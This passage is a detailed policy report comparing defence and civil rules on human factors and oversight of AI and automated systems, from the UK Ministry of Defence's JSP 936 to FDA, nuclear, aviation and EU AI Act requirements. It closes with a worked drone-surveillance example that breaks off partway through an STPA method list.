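The Ministry of Defence's *JSP 936 Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024) sets further duties for projects that use AI. It covers object recognition in surveillance systems, planning aids for commanders, and language models in personnel administration. It excludes common office tools whose output carries little risk. In the document, "must" marks a compulsory action, and "should" marks recommended practice that staff apply as far as they can.

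Projects must use human-centred design throughout the lifecycle, which means identifying the users and their needs, writing requirements with acceptance criteria, and involving users in development and testing. This duty also covers software updates and tests after a model is retrained, even if the model passed earlier user trials. "Users" includes maintainers, support staff and anyone else who comes into contact with the system.

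Projects must also analyse function allocation, the division of tasks between people and machines, for every mode and level of autonomy. The analysis must show that people remain in control of the system's effects and answerable for them, so that there is no "accountability gap". It must also explain what people do to keep the system safe and working well, and how the design helps them do it. Under these rules, Uber would have had to justify its reliance on a lone safety driver.

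The ministry calls it "essential" for training to cover a wide variety of scenarios, including edge cases, which are rare situations at the limits of what the system can handle. Trainees should practise cases that strain the human-machine team and force it to fall back on another way of working, so that they learn how far to trust the system in different conditions. The force of this passage is unclear because "essential" is neither "must" nor "should". A gate can remove the doubt by making edge-case training a contract requirement.

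### Who approves the risk, and when work must stop

An AI project must have an ethical risk assessment at the start, and another whenever a material change in its scope or outputs alters the overall risk. Assessors combine the likelihood and impact of harm into a rating that determines who must approve the project.

| Rating of the residual risk | Who approves |
|---|---|
| Critical or severe | The second permanent under-secretary, one of the ministry's most senior officials, or ministers in exceptional cases |
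| Major | A defence-wide body, such as the committees that approve requirements and investments |
| Moderate or minor | The organisation responsible for the project, such as the Army, which may delegate the decision |

Even a cheap project can go to ministers if its ethical risk is high enough. The ministry also gives special attention to novel or contentious uses of AI and to AI that helps apply physical force.

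The rating uses residual risk, the risk left when the planned controls are in place and working. This is reasonable if somebody has tested the controls, but a common control for AI is a person who checks the output. Suppose, for illustration, that a recognition system makes 200 wrong identifications a year and the assessors assume that operators will catch 95% of them, leaving ten. If operators catch only a third, as the volunteers did with constantly reliable automation in Parasuraman's experiment, about 133 get through. An untested assumption about people could therefore produce a rating that is too low and send the decision to too junior an official. The user trial should come before the rating, or the assessors should rate the risk as if the human check did not exist.

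The ministry also requires development or deployment to stop, in a safe manner, if significant negative impacts are imminent, severe harm is occurring or catastrophic risks are present. Work may resume only once the project can manage the risks sufficiently. If an operational system behaves outside its acceptable limits, staff must withdraw it until a review "at the appropriate level". The halt clause does not specify who orders a halt or who may lift it. A project should settle both before the system goes into service, because an argument about authority during an emergency could keep a dangerous system running.

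Somebody has to watch a system to notice when it has left its limits. JSP 936 requires projects to define the conditions in which the AI has shown acceptable performance, and to monitor both its performance and whether it is still operating within those conditions. When a system passes from developers to operational users, the receiving organisation's Responsible AI Senior Officer must understand and accept the risk. Each major part of the ministry must appoint a senior leader to this role to oversee its use of AI.

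### How much of this is in place

The cover note to JSP 936 describes the policy as "the aiming point or ideal end state", because many of the supporting tools were still in development. Organisations that cannot yet comply should understand the risk and plan how they will do so. JSP 936 makes the JSP 912 process compulsory for military AI, but a footnote states that JSP 912, Defence Standard 00-251 and their technical guides "do not specifically address AI technologies". Project teams therefore have to use a process designed around freezing the design before acceptance, even for systems that developers may keep retraining.

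The Ministry of Defence promised practical detail in Part 2 of JSP 936 and planned to put its framework for ethical risk assessment there. Part 1 shows who approves each rating but gives no detailed criteria for reaching it. According to *MOD AI Ethics Advisory Panel minutes 27 September 2024* (2024), staff were then still developing guidance on the evidence that teams need. Part 2 now appears to exist, since *The UK's AI Principles*, a page on the website that hosts the ministry's AI ethics training cards, directs project teams to a five-question primer in Part 2's first appendix.

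The ministry's Defence AI Centre has also published an *AI Practitioner's Handbook*. Whittaker's *AI and Defence*, a note for the law firm Burges Salmon, describes it as a guide to developing AI in line with JSP 936, arranged broadly around the system's lifecycle. The handbook can help a team organise its evidence, but it does not replace the ministry's approval.

A year after JSP 936 appeared, the Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025) summarised statements from the ministry's Responsible AI Senior Officers and described implementation as "at a formative stage". Seventeen organisations had nominated an officer, and over half had introduced guidance and training on AI ethics. In every statement, the biggest difficulty was a shortage of suitably qualified and experienced people. Turning the policy into instructions for specific uses was "an ongoing task".

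These findings are believable partly because they are unflattering, but they come from the organisations that run the projects. The officers oversee governance and do not test or certify individual systems. The ministry concludes that the level of governance matches the level of AI activity, but it does not say how many projects were refused, halted or referred to ministers. Without that number, outsiders cannot tell whether the approval table has ever changed a decision.

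### The United States

The American rules consist of a general instruction on people and a directive on weapons. DoD Instruction 5000.95, *Human Systems Integration in Defense Acquisition* (2022), requires programme managers to plan for human systems integration (HSI) early and continue it throughout the product's life. They must seek the best performance from the whole system, people included, at the lowest total cost of ownership. The instruction resembles JSP 912 in its aims and list of domains, but it is much shorter and leaves more of the method to handbooks and standards.

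DoD Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023, first issued in 2012), comes closer to a true gate. It applies to weapons with autonomous or semi-autonomous functions, and defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but does not require a person to approve each shot.

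Unless an exemption applies, an autonomous weapon needs senior approval twice, before formal development and before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part both times. The under secretary for research joins them for the first review, and the under secretary for acquisition for the second. Before development, they consider whether the design allows for human judgement and whether the plans for testing are adequate. Before fielding, they need evidence that the system, its operator interface, its procedures and its training work as intended. A substantial change to the algorithms, the targets or the operating environment can require a new review.

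The directive requires an interface that trained operators can readily understand, that shows them the status of the system, and that gives them clear procedures for switching functions on and off. Training must teach operators what the system can and cannot do in realistic conditions, and the services must review the training periodically. All of this can be tested with real operators, although the directive sets no pass marks.

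Supervised weapons that defend a crewed base or vehicle against sudden or massed attacks are exempt from the two senior reviews. A Patriot battery in its automatic mode could plausibly qualify, even though a Patriot shot down the Tornado. The duties on testing, interface and training still apply, but the most senior officials do not have to review whether the programme has met them.

The acquisition changes of 2025 and 2026 make the current status of these documents less certain. In April 2025, an executive order required the department to review its acquisition rules and remove unnecessary ones. That November, Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a "Warfighting Acquisition System" organised around faster delivery. The instruction on HSI is among the rules open to revision. The weapons directive belongs to the department's policy office, so acquisition reform is less likely to affect it directly.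 Either text may have been changed or cancelled by late 2026, so programme managers should check the department's official list of issuances before relying on it.

The reforms also affect when a gate can take place. In March 2025, Hegseth made the software acquisition pathway the preferred route for software. These projects deliver working versions at least once a year, and an agreement between the project and its sponsor commits users' time. This gives human factors specialists regular access to users, but a single large review before fielding no longer fits the schedule. *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* (2026), an analysis of that pathway, argues that static test accuracy is not enough for AI, because performance can shift with the operating context. It also argues that human oversight can determine whether a capability is acceptable to deploy and to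 keep using. By that argument, evidence about the operators would need to be renewed as the system and its surroundings change.

### NATO and the European Defence Agency

NATO adopted principles for the responsible use of AI in 2021, including accountability, reliability and the ability to intervene when a system behaves in unintended ways. In November 2024, the Ministry of Defence reported that the alliance's Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board was developing a certification standard for responsible AI. The Joint Air Power Competence Centre (JAPCC) in Germany offers an AI handbook for NATO's military leaders. The EU's European Defence Agency published a white paper on trustworthy AI in defence in 2025.

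These documents can give allies a common vocabulary, which helps when one country wants to use another's system. They create a gate in a national project only if the country adopts them in its own rules or contracts. The EU's AI Act does not create one either, because it excludes systems used exclusively for military purposes.

### Which duties bind, and who can relax them

| Rule | Standing | Who can relax it |
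|---|---|---|
| JSP 912, Part 1 | Compulsory for all UK defence acquisition | The project team tailors the work, and the ministry has the final say |
| JSP 912, Part 2 | Guidance, although much of it uses "shall" | The ministry's HFI policy team agrees changes to the process |
| Defence Standard 00-251 | Binds a supplier through its contract | The project team selects the requirements, and the policy team agrees departures from those on process |
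| JSP 936, "must" | Compulsory for UK defence AI within its scope | No single official; the project must assess and manage the added risk |
| JSP 936, "should" | Recommended practice | Those applying it, according to the context |
| DoDI 5000.95 | Compulsory for US defence programmes while in force | The official who approves the programme can tailor the work |
| DoDD 3000.09 | Compulsory for the weapons it covers while in force | The deputy secretary can waive the senior reviews for urgent military need, but not the legal review |
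| NATO and European Defence Agency guidance | Advisory for national projects | Each country decides whether to adopt it |

Part 1 of the Ministry of Defence's JSP 912 (version 2.0, November 2021) makes human factors integration compulsory for new equipment, off-the-shelf purchases, technology demonstrators and upgrades, but deliberately does not prescribe a single set of detailed activities. Part 2 gives the detail, as best practice to be applied with common sense. The 2024 guidance cites a version 3.0 of Part 1, so anyone quoting a clause in a contract should check it against that version.

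Tailoring the process is normal. A team buying a finished product has little need for a long design stage, and the ministry warns that demanding too many documents produces "valueless reports" in place of useful analysis. It also expects teams to drop very few core activities completely, whatever the type of project. Teams should justify any reduction by referring to the risks in the early analysis. If they cite only the schedule, the reduction needs closer scrutiny, especially when commanders want the equipment quickly.

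The HFI policy team is supposed to agree any tailoring of the process early in the project and provide assurance that teams are applying the process properly. However, the Ministry of Defence admits in the same guidance that this team has the resources only for an initial consultation. Someone judging a gate should therefore ask for the written agreement, check its date, and find out whether anyone has reviewed it since the design changed.

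## What civil regulators require before approval

A civil regulator decides whether a company may sell an infusion pump or start up a reactor. It is not the customer, and it acts on behalf of patients and people living nearby who have no say in the contract. In defence, the ministry that judges the evidence about people also buys the equipment, so it can accept a shortfall if it needs the equipment badly enough.

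### Medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sets out detailed expectations for testing devices with users in *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices* (2016). These are formally recommendations, and a manufacturer may use another approach that satisfies the law. But FDA also decides whether the device goes on sale, so the manufacturer has to convince FDA that the other approach is sufficient.

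Human factors work on a medical device starts with a use-related risk analysis, a table of every task a user performs with the device. *Content of Human Factors Information in Medical Device Marketing Submissions, Final Guidance* (Fiala and Maiorana, 2026) lists the table's columns: the task, the possible use error, the hazardous situation, the harm, its severity, whether the task is critical, the measure that controls the risk, and the test of that measure. For a drug infusion pump, one row might cover a nurse who leaves out a decimal point and gives a fatal tenfold overdose. The control might be a software limit on the dose, and the test might be a simulated emergency.

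A task is critical if doing it wrongly, or not at all, would or could seriously harm the patient or user. FDA gives severity more weight than probability because it considers the probability of a use error very hard to determine, and because many use errors are not anticipated until someone watches people use the device. The UK Ministry of Defence's ethical risk rating, by contrast, also includes likelihood.

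Manufacturers should reduce risks first by changing the design, then by adding guards or alarms, and only then through instructions and training, which users forget. During development they run formative tests, small trials of mock-ups and prototypes, to find faults while they are still cheap to fix. Emergo by UL (2023), a consultancy, reports that regulators strongly encourage these tests but don't require them, and that a device rarely passes the final test without at least one round of formative testing.

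That final test, called human factors validation, uses the finished design. Participants should represent the real users, perform every critical task and work in realistic conditions, such as dim light or several alarms at once. They should receive the same training as real users, which may be none. Testers should not prompt them or ask them to think aloud. Each participant gets one attempt with a public defibrillator, because a bystander at a cardiac arrest would have only one.

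FDA recommends at least 15 participants from each distinct user population. Populations are distinct if their characteristics or tasks would change how they use the device, so a pump for nurses, adult patients and teenagers would need at least 45 people. Testing with 15 people will expose common errors but often miss rare ones. FDA reissued the guidance in August 2026. Research Collective, a human factors consultancy, reports that the agency's list of changes covers definitions, documentation and a deleted appendix. Emergo by UL's *FDA Updates Landmark Human Factors Guidance for Medical Devices* (2026) describes the core expectations as unchanged. Neither source mentions a new minimum, so 15 per population is still the number to plan for.

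FDA does not set a required success rate for test participants or accept one from the manufacturer. Slides from a National Academies board on human-systems integration give an example of an unacceptable criterion: 90% of first-time users will program an intravenous pump in under five minutes. Some manufacturers had claimed to beat such targets without explaining the risk from the failures. If 14 of 15 nurses set the pump correctly and the other gives a tenfold overdose, the overdose matters more than the 93% success rate. British defence projects agree a threshold in advance, which works for a ticket machine because a failed purchase only delays the passenger.

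After a serious error, the manufacturer has to find the cause and either fix the design or show that no further change would reduce the risk. If it proposes clearer instructions or more training, it needs new data showing that they work. FDA can ask for more information or refuse to let the device be sold.

Since 1 August 2026, a second guidance document has set out how much of this evidence to submit. FDA's transcript of a public briefing (2026) describes three categories. A modified device with no change to its interface, users, uses, setting, training or labelling needs only a conclusion and a short summary. A device without new or affected critical tasks, such as a new single-use blood lancet, needs a written rationale. For a device with such tasks, the manufacturer considers the interface's history and complexity and the adequacy of existing safeguards, then submits either validation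 data or a rationale for omitting the data. Replacing the monochrome screen on an implanted pump's programmer with a touchscreen, for example, calls for a full report and a new test.

The categories affect only what the manufacturer submits, and FDA does not automatically exempt any device from human factors work. Lenz (2026), in *FDA Issues Final Guidance for Content of Human Factors Information*, warns manufacturers to have test results ready even if they believe the guidance does not require them. Still, the manufacturer, which would pay for the test, first judges whether FDA needs to see the results.

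Outside the United States, manufacturers usually follow the international standard IEC 62366-1, which FDA also recognises, according to the Johner Institute, another consultancy. The standard describes much the same process, from specifying the users and the hazardous scenarios to a final "summative" evaluation, but sets no minimum number of participants. MedDeviceGuide, a website for manufacturers, explains the reasoning behind the standard by describing a clinician twelve hours into a shift in a noisy intensive care unit as a normal user, not a defective component. In the EU, a government-authorised organisation called a notified body checks the evidence for all but the lowest-risk devices.

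### AI in medical devices

In one of FDA's examples for the new categories, a manufacturer improves the algorithm in software that detects gut lesions but leaves the interface alone. The change falls into the lowest category and needs no new user data. This makes sense if the only concern is whether doctors can read the screen, but a more reliable algorithm may lead doctors to search less carefully for the lesions it misses, as the experiments on automation complacency suggest. The UK's JSP 936 is stricter because its duty to use human-centred design also covers retrained models.

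FDA's draft guidance on AI-enabled devices, issued in January 2025, treats misunderstood or missing information as a risk. For example, users may not realise that a device performs worse on one subtype of a disease. The draft recommends labelling that explains the degree of automation, the known limitations and the performance in important subgroups. Patients count as users if they make decisions based on the output. In *FDA’s Human Factors Expectations for AI-enabled Software Functions*, Henry and Forton (2026) describe the draft's human factors advice as fairly extensive. The guidance was still a draft when they wrote in February 2026, but FDA has listed it for finalisation. Only a test can show whether a radiologist looks harder for a rare tumour after reading on the label that the software often misses it.

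Regulation of generative AI medical devices is at an earlier stage. FDA published a discussion paper on them in August 2026, but it sets no requirements. According to Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026), FDA is considering assessing these devices somewhat as hospitals assess clinicians, with benchmarks of knowledge and safety behaviour followed by confirmation in real or representative clinical conditions. FDA would rate risk by how independently the device acts and how much harm a wrong output could do. Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) adds that FDA is weighing whether to accept more uncertainty before approval and rely more on monitoring afterwards. In the discussion paper, FDA acknowledges that some users might not recognise a wrong output. A benchmark of the device alone cannot measure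 whether they do, so the confirmation stage would have to include the people who will use the device.

### Nuclear control rooms

In 1979, operators at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania took an indicator light to mean that a relief valve had closed. The light showed only that the control system had signalled the valve to close, but the valve was stuck open. A rule adopted after the accident requires applicants to submit a control room design that reflects state-of-the-art human factors principles before they commit to building the panels. It is one of the few civil rules that set a human factors gate before the money is spent.

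Staff at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) review applications against NUREG-0711, the *Human Factors Engineering Program Review Model*, last revised in 2012. It has twelve elements:

- Planning and analysis: programme management, operating experience, function allocation, task analysis, staffing and qualifications, and the human actions most important to safety
- Design: interfaces, procedures and training
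- Testing: verification and validation
- Implementation and operation: checking the plant as built, and monitoring human performance afterwards

The model has also been used outside the NRC. Austrian, Sawyer and colleagues report in *Systematic Approach to Assessing the Readiness of a Technology* that the developers of the American human readiness scale used it, along with JSP 912, to check their work.

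The main test is integrated system validation. Crews of qualified operators run a high-fidelity simulator through normal operation, equipment failures and accidents, using the final interfaces and procedures. Evaluators measure what happens to the plant, whether the crew completes its tasks in time, and the crew's workload and situational awareness. The applicant sets the acceptance criteria beforehand. If a crew fails to meet one, the applicant has to find out why, correct the design, procedures or training, and test again where necessary.

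The evidence can also change how many operators a plant needs. NuScale, which develops small reactors, proposed having six licensed operators run up to twelve reactors from one control room, an arrangement the NRC's staffing rules did not cover. It tested the proposal with crews in a simulator, and the NRC accepted it. Timing is a weakness, because some applicants have left the full validation until after the NRC certified the design. The NRC can still stop the plant from loading fuel, but a redesign at that stage is very expensive. A 2025 executive order told the NRC to overhaul its regulations by late 2026, so applicants should check which version applies.

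### Aircraft

For large aircraft, the main provision on crew error is section 25.1302 of the certification rules, which Europe adopted in 2007 and the United States in 2013. Equipment must give the crew the controls and information they need, behave predictably and let them intervene. As far as practicable, it must also help them manage the errors that can reasonably be expected in service. The rule covers mistakes that even trained pilots acting in good faith make, but not malice, serious disregard for safety or lapses of skill in flying the aircraft by hand.

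Manufacturers show compliance through analysis and through evaluations with pilots in mock-ups, simulators and aircraft, and they provide more evidence for new or complex equipment. The rule sets no minimum number of participants. If the evidence falls short, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) or the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) can withhold the type certificate, which approves the design.

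The FAA delegates much of the checking to authorised employees of the manufacturer. After the 737 MAX crashes, Congress barred the agency from delegating certain findings on critical design features of large airliners until it has reviewed and validated the assumptions about human factors itself.

EASA's 2024 concept paper on machine learning sorts AI by the part that people play:

| Level | Relationship | What the AI does |
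|---|---|---|
| 1A | Assistance | Extends what a person can perceive or analyse |
| 1B | Assistance | Supports a person's decisions and choice of action |
| 2A | Teaming: cooperation | Carries out assigned tasks towards the person's goal, under the person's full authority |
| 2B | Teaming: collaboration | Works on a shared goal, adjusts the plan with the person and holds some authority |
| 3A and 3B | Advanced automation | Acts under limited human supervision (3A) or none (3B) |

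The paper's detailed guidance covers levels 1 and 2, including how the system explains itself to its users and how the team handles errors. In November 2025, EASA published its first regulatory proposal on AI, NPA 2025-07, and took comments until February 2026. It planned a second proposal to apply the general framework to particular parts of aviation. Proposals are not binding, so applicants should check what EASA has since adopted. Where EASA has adopted nothing that applies, they should agree with it on the evidence needed for each project.

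### The EU AI Act

The AI Act puts duties on the providers and deployers of high-risk systems. These systems include AI for recruitment, credit scoring and exam marking, and AI safety components in some regulated products.

Article 9 of the EU AI Act requires the provider to manage risks throughout the system's life, under both intended use and reasonably foreseeable misuse. The provider must consider the knowledge, experience and training it can expect of the deployer, and test the system against measures chosen in advance. Article 14 requires a design that lets people oversee the system effectively. They must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, disregard its output and stop it.

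Article 26 requires deployers to follow the instructions, assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, and monitor the system. A deployer that has reason to think the system presents a risk must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities. This makes operator readiness a legal duty, although neither article prescribes a trial with representative users. The chatbot trial with trained doctors also suggests that awareness of automation bias is a weak safeguard. In *Use of ANSI/HFES Human Readiness Level to Ensure Safety in Automation*, Johnsen and Aminoff (2024) studied autonomous ships and the oil and gas industry and found unresolved questions about the competence, resources and authority of human overseers.

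None of these high-risk duties applies yet. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, the Digital Omnibus entered into force in July 2026 and postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The original dates were August 2026 and August 2027. Aircraft are covered separately by EU aviation rules, which must take the Act's requirements into account.

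### Who can refuse

| Regime | Evidence about users | When | Who judges it | If it falls short |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US medical devices | Use-related risk analysis and, where needed, a validation test of critical tasks | Before sale | FDA, after the manufacturer proposes what to submit | FDA asks for more or refuses |
| US nuclear control rooms | Twelve-element programme, with crews tested in a simulator | During licensing, or for some designs before fuel loading | NRC | The applicant corrects and retests, and the NRC can withhold permission |
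| Large aircraft | Analysis and evaluations with pilots | Before the type certificate | FAA or EASA, partly through authorised company staff | No certificate until the applicant resolves it |
| High-risk AI in the EU | Risk management and oversight measures, with no prescribed user trial | Before sale, once the duties apply | The provider for most Annex III uses, or a notified body for some systems | Authorities can order correction or withdrawal and impose fines |

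For most Annex III uses, the provider assesses its own system, signs a declaration and puts it on the market. A company selling software that ranks job applicants can decide for itself that recruiters will be able to oversee it. Authorities can demand the file later, and fines for breaches give companies a real incentive to comply, since they can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher for a large company. But employers may already have rejected thousands of applicants by the time anyone outside the company reads the file. Some biometric systems need assessment by a notified body, and AI in a medical device generally goes through the device's own approval process.

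Review by a regulator does not guarantee a sound test either, because in all four regimes the developer runs most of the tests and the regulator depends on the developer's choice of scenarios and participants. FDA encourages manufacturers to submit a draft protocol before testing, so the agency can object before anyone knows the result. A company that certifies itself could copy this at low cost by having an independent specialist approve the protocol and receive the full results.

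### Whether the requirements reduce errors

There is little direct evidence that these requirements have reduced use errors. The FDA receives reports of harm from devices, but the reports are incomplete and do not show how often people used the devices without trouble. A rise in reports can mean more errors or better reporting. Few new nuclear control rooms have opened since the NRC introduced its review model. Flying became safer during the decades in which section 25.1302 took effect, but engines, training and air traffic control also improved, and many aircraft in service have older designs that the rule did not cover.

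The underlying methods have better evidence behind them. In *Patient Safety, Potential Adverse Drug Events, and Medical Device Design* (2001), Lin, Vicente and Doyle used human factors methods to redesign the interface of a commercial pain-relief pump, and nurses made fewer programming errors with the new version. This supports redesigning pumps, but it does not show that pumps improve when a regulator demands evidence. Emergo by UL says that devices rarely pass validation without earlier testing. This suggests that the final test catches faults, though the firm sells human factors services.

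FDA is better placed than anyone outside the agency to find out whether devices that did well in tests with 15 nurses in a simulated ward went on to cause fewer errors in real wards. It holds both the manufacturers' validation results and the later reports of harm, and could link the two. It would also need figures from hospitals on how often they used each device.

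## Before design: users, division of work and misuse

Defence ministries, the FDA and the nuclear regulator all expect a developer to study users and their tasks before engineers settle the design. A small team can do most of this work without a prototype, using a spreadsheet, some recorded data and access to the people who use the current equipment, so expense rarely justifies skipping it.

An invented example, with invented numbers, illustrates the steps. An army flies unarmed surveillance drones, each with its own operator, who watches the video for vehicles and people. The army wants one operator to supervise four drones with the help of an AI aid, which flags any object that may be of interest by drawing a box around it and sounding a tone. The operator opens each flag and accepts or rejects it, and accepted flags go to a headquarters as reports.

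### Early human factors analysis

The first job is to find out how people get on with the present equipment. The team can draw on accident records, user feedback and the risk registers of earlier projects. For the drones, the records might show that operators miss more vehicles in the last hour of a shift. They might also show a benefit worth keeping, that an operator who follows one aircraft all day talks to the troops below it and knows what they are looking for. An operator with four aircraft may lose that knowledge, and a specification covering only the aid would not address the loss.

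Next, the team lists the users. In JSP 936, the Ministry of Defence counts anyone whom a system affects as a user. For the drones, the users include the operators and their shift supervisor, the technicians who repair the ground station, the engineers who retrain the model and the headquarters staff who read the reports. They also include a farmer whose tractor the aid marks as a military vehicle. He will never take part in a trial, so somebody has to represent his interests, for example by setting a limit on false reports.

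JSP 912 calls for a "target audience description" of the people who will operate, maintain and support the system, covering their physical and psychological characteristics, selection, career paths and training. This description can expose problems that no screen design would solve. For example, if the army moves its drone operators to new posts every two years and the system takes a year to master, operators will spend half of each posting learning it.

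The team then holds a workshop with users, trainers, engineers and safety staff, who use the five HFI domains as prompts and score each risk for probability and impact. The results go into the register. In the table, an issue is a problem that already exists, and a dependency is something the project needs from somebody else.

| Kind | Entry for the drone aid | Owner | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
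| Risk | Operators stop searching video that the aid has not flagged | HFI Focus | Compare missed vehicles with and without the aid, using recorded video |
| Assumption | An operator needs about 20 seconds to deal with a flag | Trials officer | Time ten current operators |
| Issue | The present ground station has room for only two screens | Equipment manager | Mock up a four-aircraft display on two screens |
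| Dependency | The training school must run a new course before the first delivery | Training lead | Agree a date with the school |
| Opportunity | Current crews brief each other well at handover | Shift supervisor | Write the briefing into the new procedures |

The Ministry of Defence also wants each entry to record its source and status. The source matters because an entry based on watching operators deserves more weight than a guess made in the workshop. Assumptions need the closest review at a gate. Boeing's assumption about how 737 MAX pilots would react, which the company's own simulator test contradicted, would have been a single entry in such a register.

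### Task analysis

A task analysis breaks a job into steps and records what prompts each one, what information the person needs, how long it takes and what happens next. The usual form is hierarchical task analysis, which the psychologists John Annett and Keith Duncan developed in the 1960s. The analyst starts with a goal, splits it into tasks, and keeps splitting those until more detail would no longer help the design.

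For each flag, the drone operator hears the tone, switches to the right aircraft's video, finds the box, compares the object with the day's briefing, accepts or rejects the flag, and returns to the overview. Suppose this takes 20 seconds, and each aircraft produces a flag every two minutes on average. Four aircraft then produce two flags a minute, or 40 seconds of work per minute.

Flags do not arrive evenly, so some have to wait. If they arrive at random and each takes exactly 20 seconds to handle, queueing theory gives an average wait of T × b / (2 × (1 − b)), where T is the handling time and b is the fraction of time the operator is busy.

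| Aircraft per operator | Work in each minute | Average wait before the operator opens a flag |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 40 seconds | 20 seconds |
| 5 | 50 seconds | 50 seconds |
| 6 | 60 seconds | Grows without limit |

If a moving vehicle stays in view for about 30 seconds, a fifth aircraft makes many of the flags useless. The team can work this out before anyone writes software.

Real operators are likely to do worse than the formula predicts, because they also have to remember what each aircraft was doing. In *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, Mary Cummings and Paul Mitchell (2008) simulated one operator controlling several drones. Their estimate of how many aircraft the operator could handle fell by up to 67% once they counted the time aircraft spent waiting for attention. The aircraft waited mainly because the operator had lost track of the situation.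 An army that uses the formula to plan staffing should therefore treat four aircraft as an upper limit until a trial shows otherwise.

### Dividing the work between person and machine

The oldest method of function allocation is to list what people and machines each do better. Paul Fitts and his colleagues drew up the best-known list in a 1951 report on air traffic control. They judged people better at recognising patterns, improvising and making judgements, and machines better at fast responses, repetitive work, calculation and doing many things at once. For the drones, following the list means that the aid does the watching and the operator makes the judgements.

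This is a sensible first draft, but it treats each function separately. *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?* (Sidney Dekker and David Woods, 2002), whose initials stand for "men are better at, machines are better at", objects that automation creates new work as it removes old work. The drone operator no longer watches one video continuously, but now has to manage a queue and judge how far to trust the aid in the current light and terrain. A list of existing functions omits both tasks because they are new.

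A second approach is to decide how much of each function to automate. In 1978, Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank described ten levels of automation, from a person who does everything to a computer that acts and ignores the person. In between, the computer may offer suggestions, act if the person approves, or act unless the person objects in time. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) applied such a scale separately to gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. The drone aid automates analysis to a high level but leaves the choice of action to the operator.

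Raising the level of automation to save time could mean that operators miss the chance to stop a report. For instance, if each report were sent automatically unless the operator objected within ten seconds, many would go out before the operator had opened the flag, because the average wait is 20 seconds. Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues (2014) combined 18 experiments and found that more automation improved routine performance and reduced workload, but left people less able to cope when it failed. The harm was greatest when automation went beyond analysing information and began to select actions. Laboratory tasks may exaggerate or understate the effect on a trained crew, but the finding is a good reason to leave acceptance with the operator unless a trial supports the change.

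In dynamic allocation, the division of work changes during the task, when the system detects a heavy load or the operator asks for help. Dynamic allocation can also keep people alert. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996) returned an automated task to manual control for ten minutes and found that volunteers were better at spotting the automation's failures afterwards. The drone operator might search one aircraft's video without the aid for a few minutes each hour. But the operator must always know who is doing what. If the aid stops sorting flags for one aircraft and the operator does not notice, nobody is watching that video.

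Bainbridge's warning about unpractised skills is part of a wider objection that applies to all three approaches. Designers automate the tasks they know how to specify and leave the rest to the operator, whose job may then be an arbitrary collection of tasks that nobody planned. These tasks usually include the hardest cases. If the drone aid handles trucks on open roads in daylight, the operator's judgement matters most for half-hidden shapes under trees at dusk. Bainbridge added that operators often have to monitor a machine installed because it does the job better than they do, so they may have no good way of telling when it is wrong.

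A team can write a job description for the work that automation leaves to people, then ask whether an ordinary operator could do that work at three in the morning with only the practice the rest of the shift provides. If not, the team has to change the division of work, the staffing or its claims about the system.

Boardman and McNeish, in *Context Appropriate Human Involvement Across the AI System Lifecycle*, offer a more detailed check on whether the person is really in control. They work at Dstl, the Ministry of Defence's research laboratory, and draw on NATO research, although their paper is not ministry policy. Six dimensions describe a person's control over an AI system:

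- freedom to choose among the possible courses of action
- ability to change the system's behaviour, either live or by setting limits in advance
- time to decide and act
- understanding of the situation
- understanding of the system's state and the reasons for its output
- ability to predict what the system will do

Each is a matter of degree. The operator with a ten-second veto has the ability to stop a report but often lacks the time. This is close to what diplomats have begun to call "nominal" human control, in which a person is there to satisfy a policy, and may take the blame, but cannot affect the outcome.

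Boardman and McNeish accept that live supervision is sometimes impossible because an enemy jams the link, events move too fast or there are too many systems to watch. Control must then come earlier, through limits on where, when and how the system may act. For example, the army could restrict the drone aid to terrain where it has been tested and forbid it to send reports by itself. Their framework helps a team ask questions but comes with no trial data, and they write that specific methods still need significant work.

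### Finding errors and foreseeable misuse

Analysts can use a finished task analysis to search systematically for possible errors. One method is SHERPA, the Systematic Human Error Reduction and Prediction Approach, which David Embrey published in 1986 and Ghasemi and colleagues used at the methanol plant. The analyst classifies each of the smallest steps as an action, a check, a selection, getting information or passing it on. Each class has a short list of typical errors. A check, for instance, can be left out, done incompletely or done on the wrong object. For each credible error, the analyst records its consequence, whether a later step would reveal it, its likelihood and severity, and a remedy.

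| Step | Possible error | Consequence | Chance of recovery | Design change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switch to the flagged aircraft's video | Selects the wrong aircraft | Sees an empty road and rejects a real vehicle | Poor | Each flag opens its own video |
| Compare the object with the briefing | Skips the check because the queue is long | Reports a tractor as a military vehicle | Headquarters may notice | Show the briefing beside the box, and cap the aircraft per operator |
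| Accept or reject the flag | Presses the wrong button | Sends a false report or loses a true one | Good if the operator can undo it | Separate the buttons and add an undo |
| Return to the overview | Stays on one video | Misses events on the other three | At the next tone | Return automatically after a decision |

None of these changes depends on better operators. Chris Baber and Neville Stanton (1996) applied the method to a London Underground ticket machine, and its predictions agreed well with the errors they saw passengers make. The agreement might be weaker for drone operators, whose work involves more judgement and less button-pressing. The results also depend on what the analyst considers credible.

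SHERPA follows the person doing the task and can miss decisions made elsewhere. STPA, or System-Theoretic Process Analysis, casts a wider net. Nancy Leveson of MIT developed it around control rather than individual steps. The team first names the losses it wants to prevent, then draws a diagram of who controls what and what feedback they receive. For each control action, it considers four ways of causing harm:

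1. Nobody takes the action when it is needed.
2. Somebody takes it when it is dangerous.
3. It comes too early, too late or in the wrong order.
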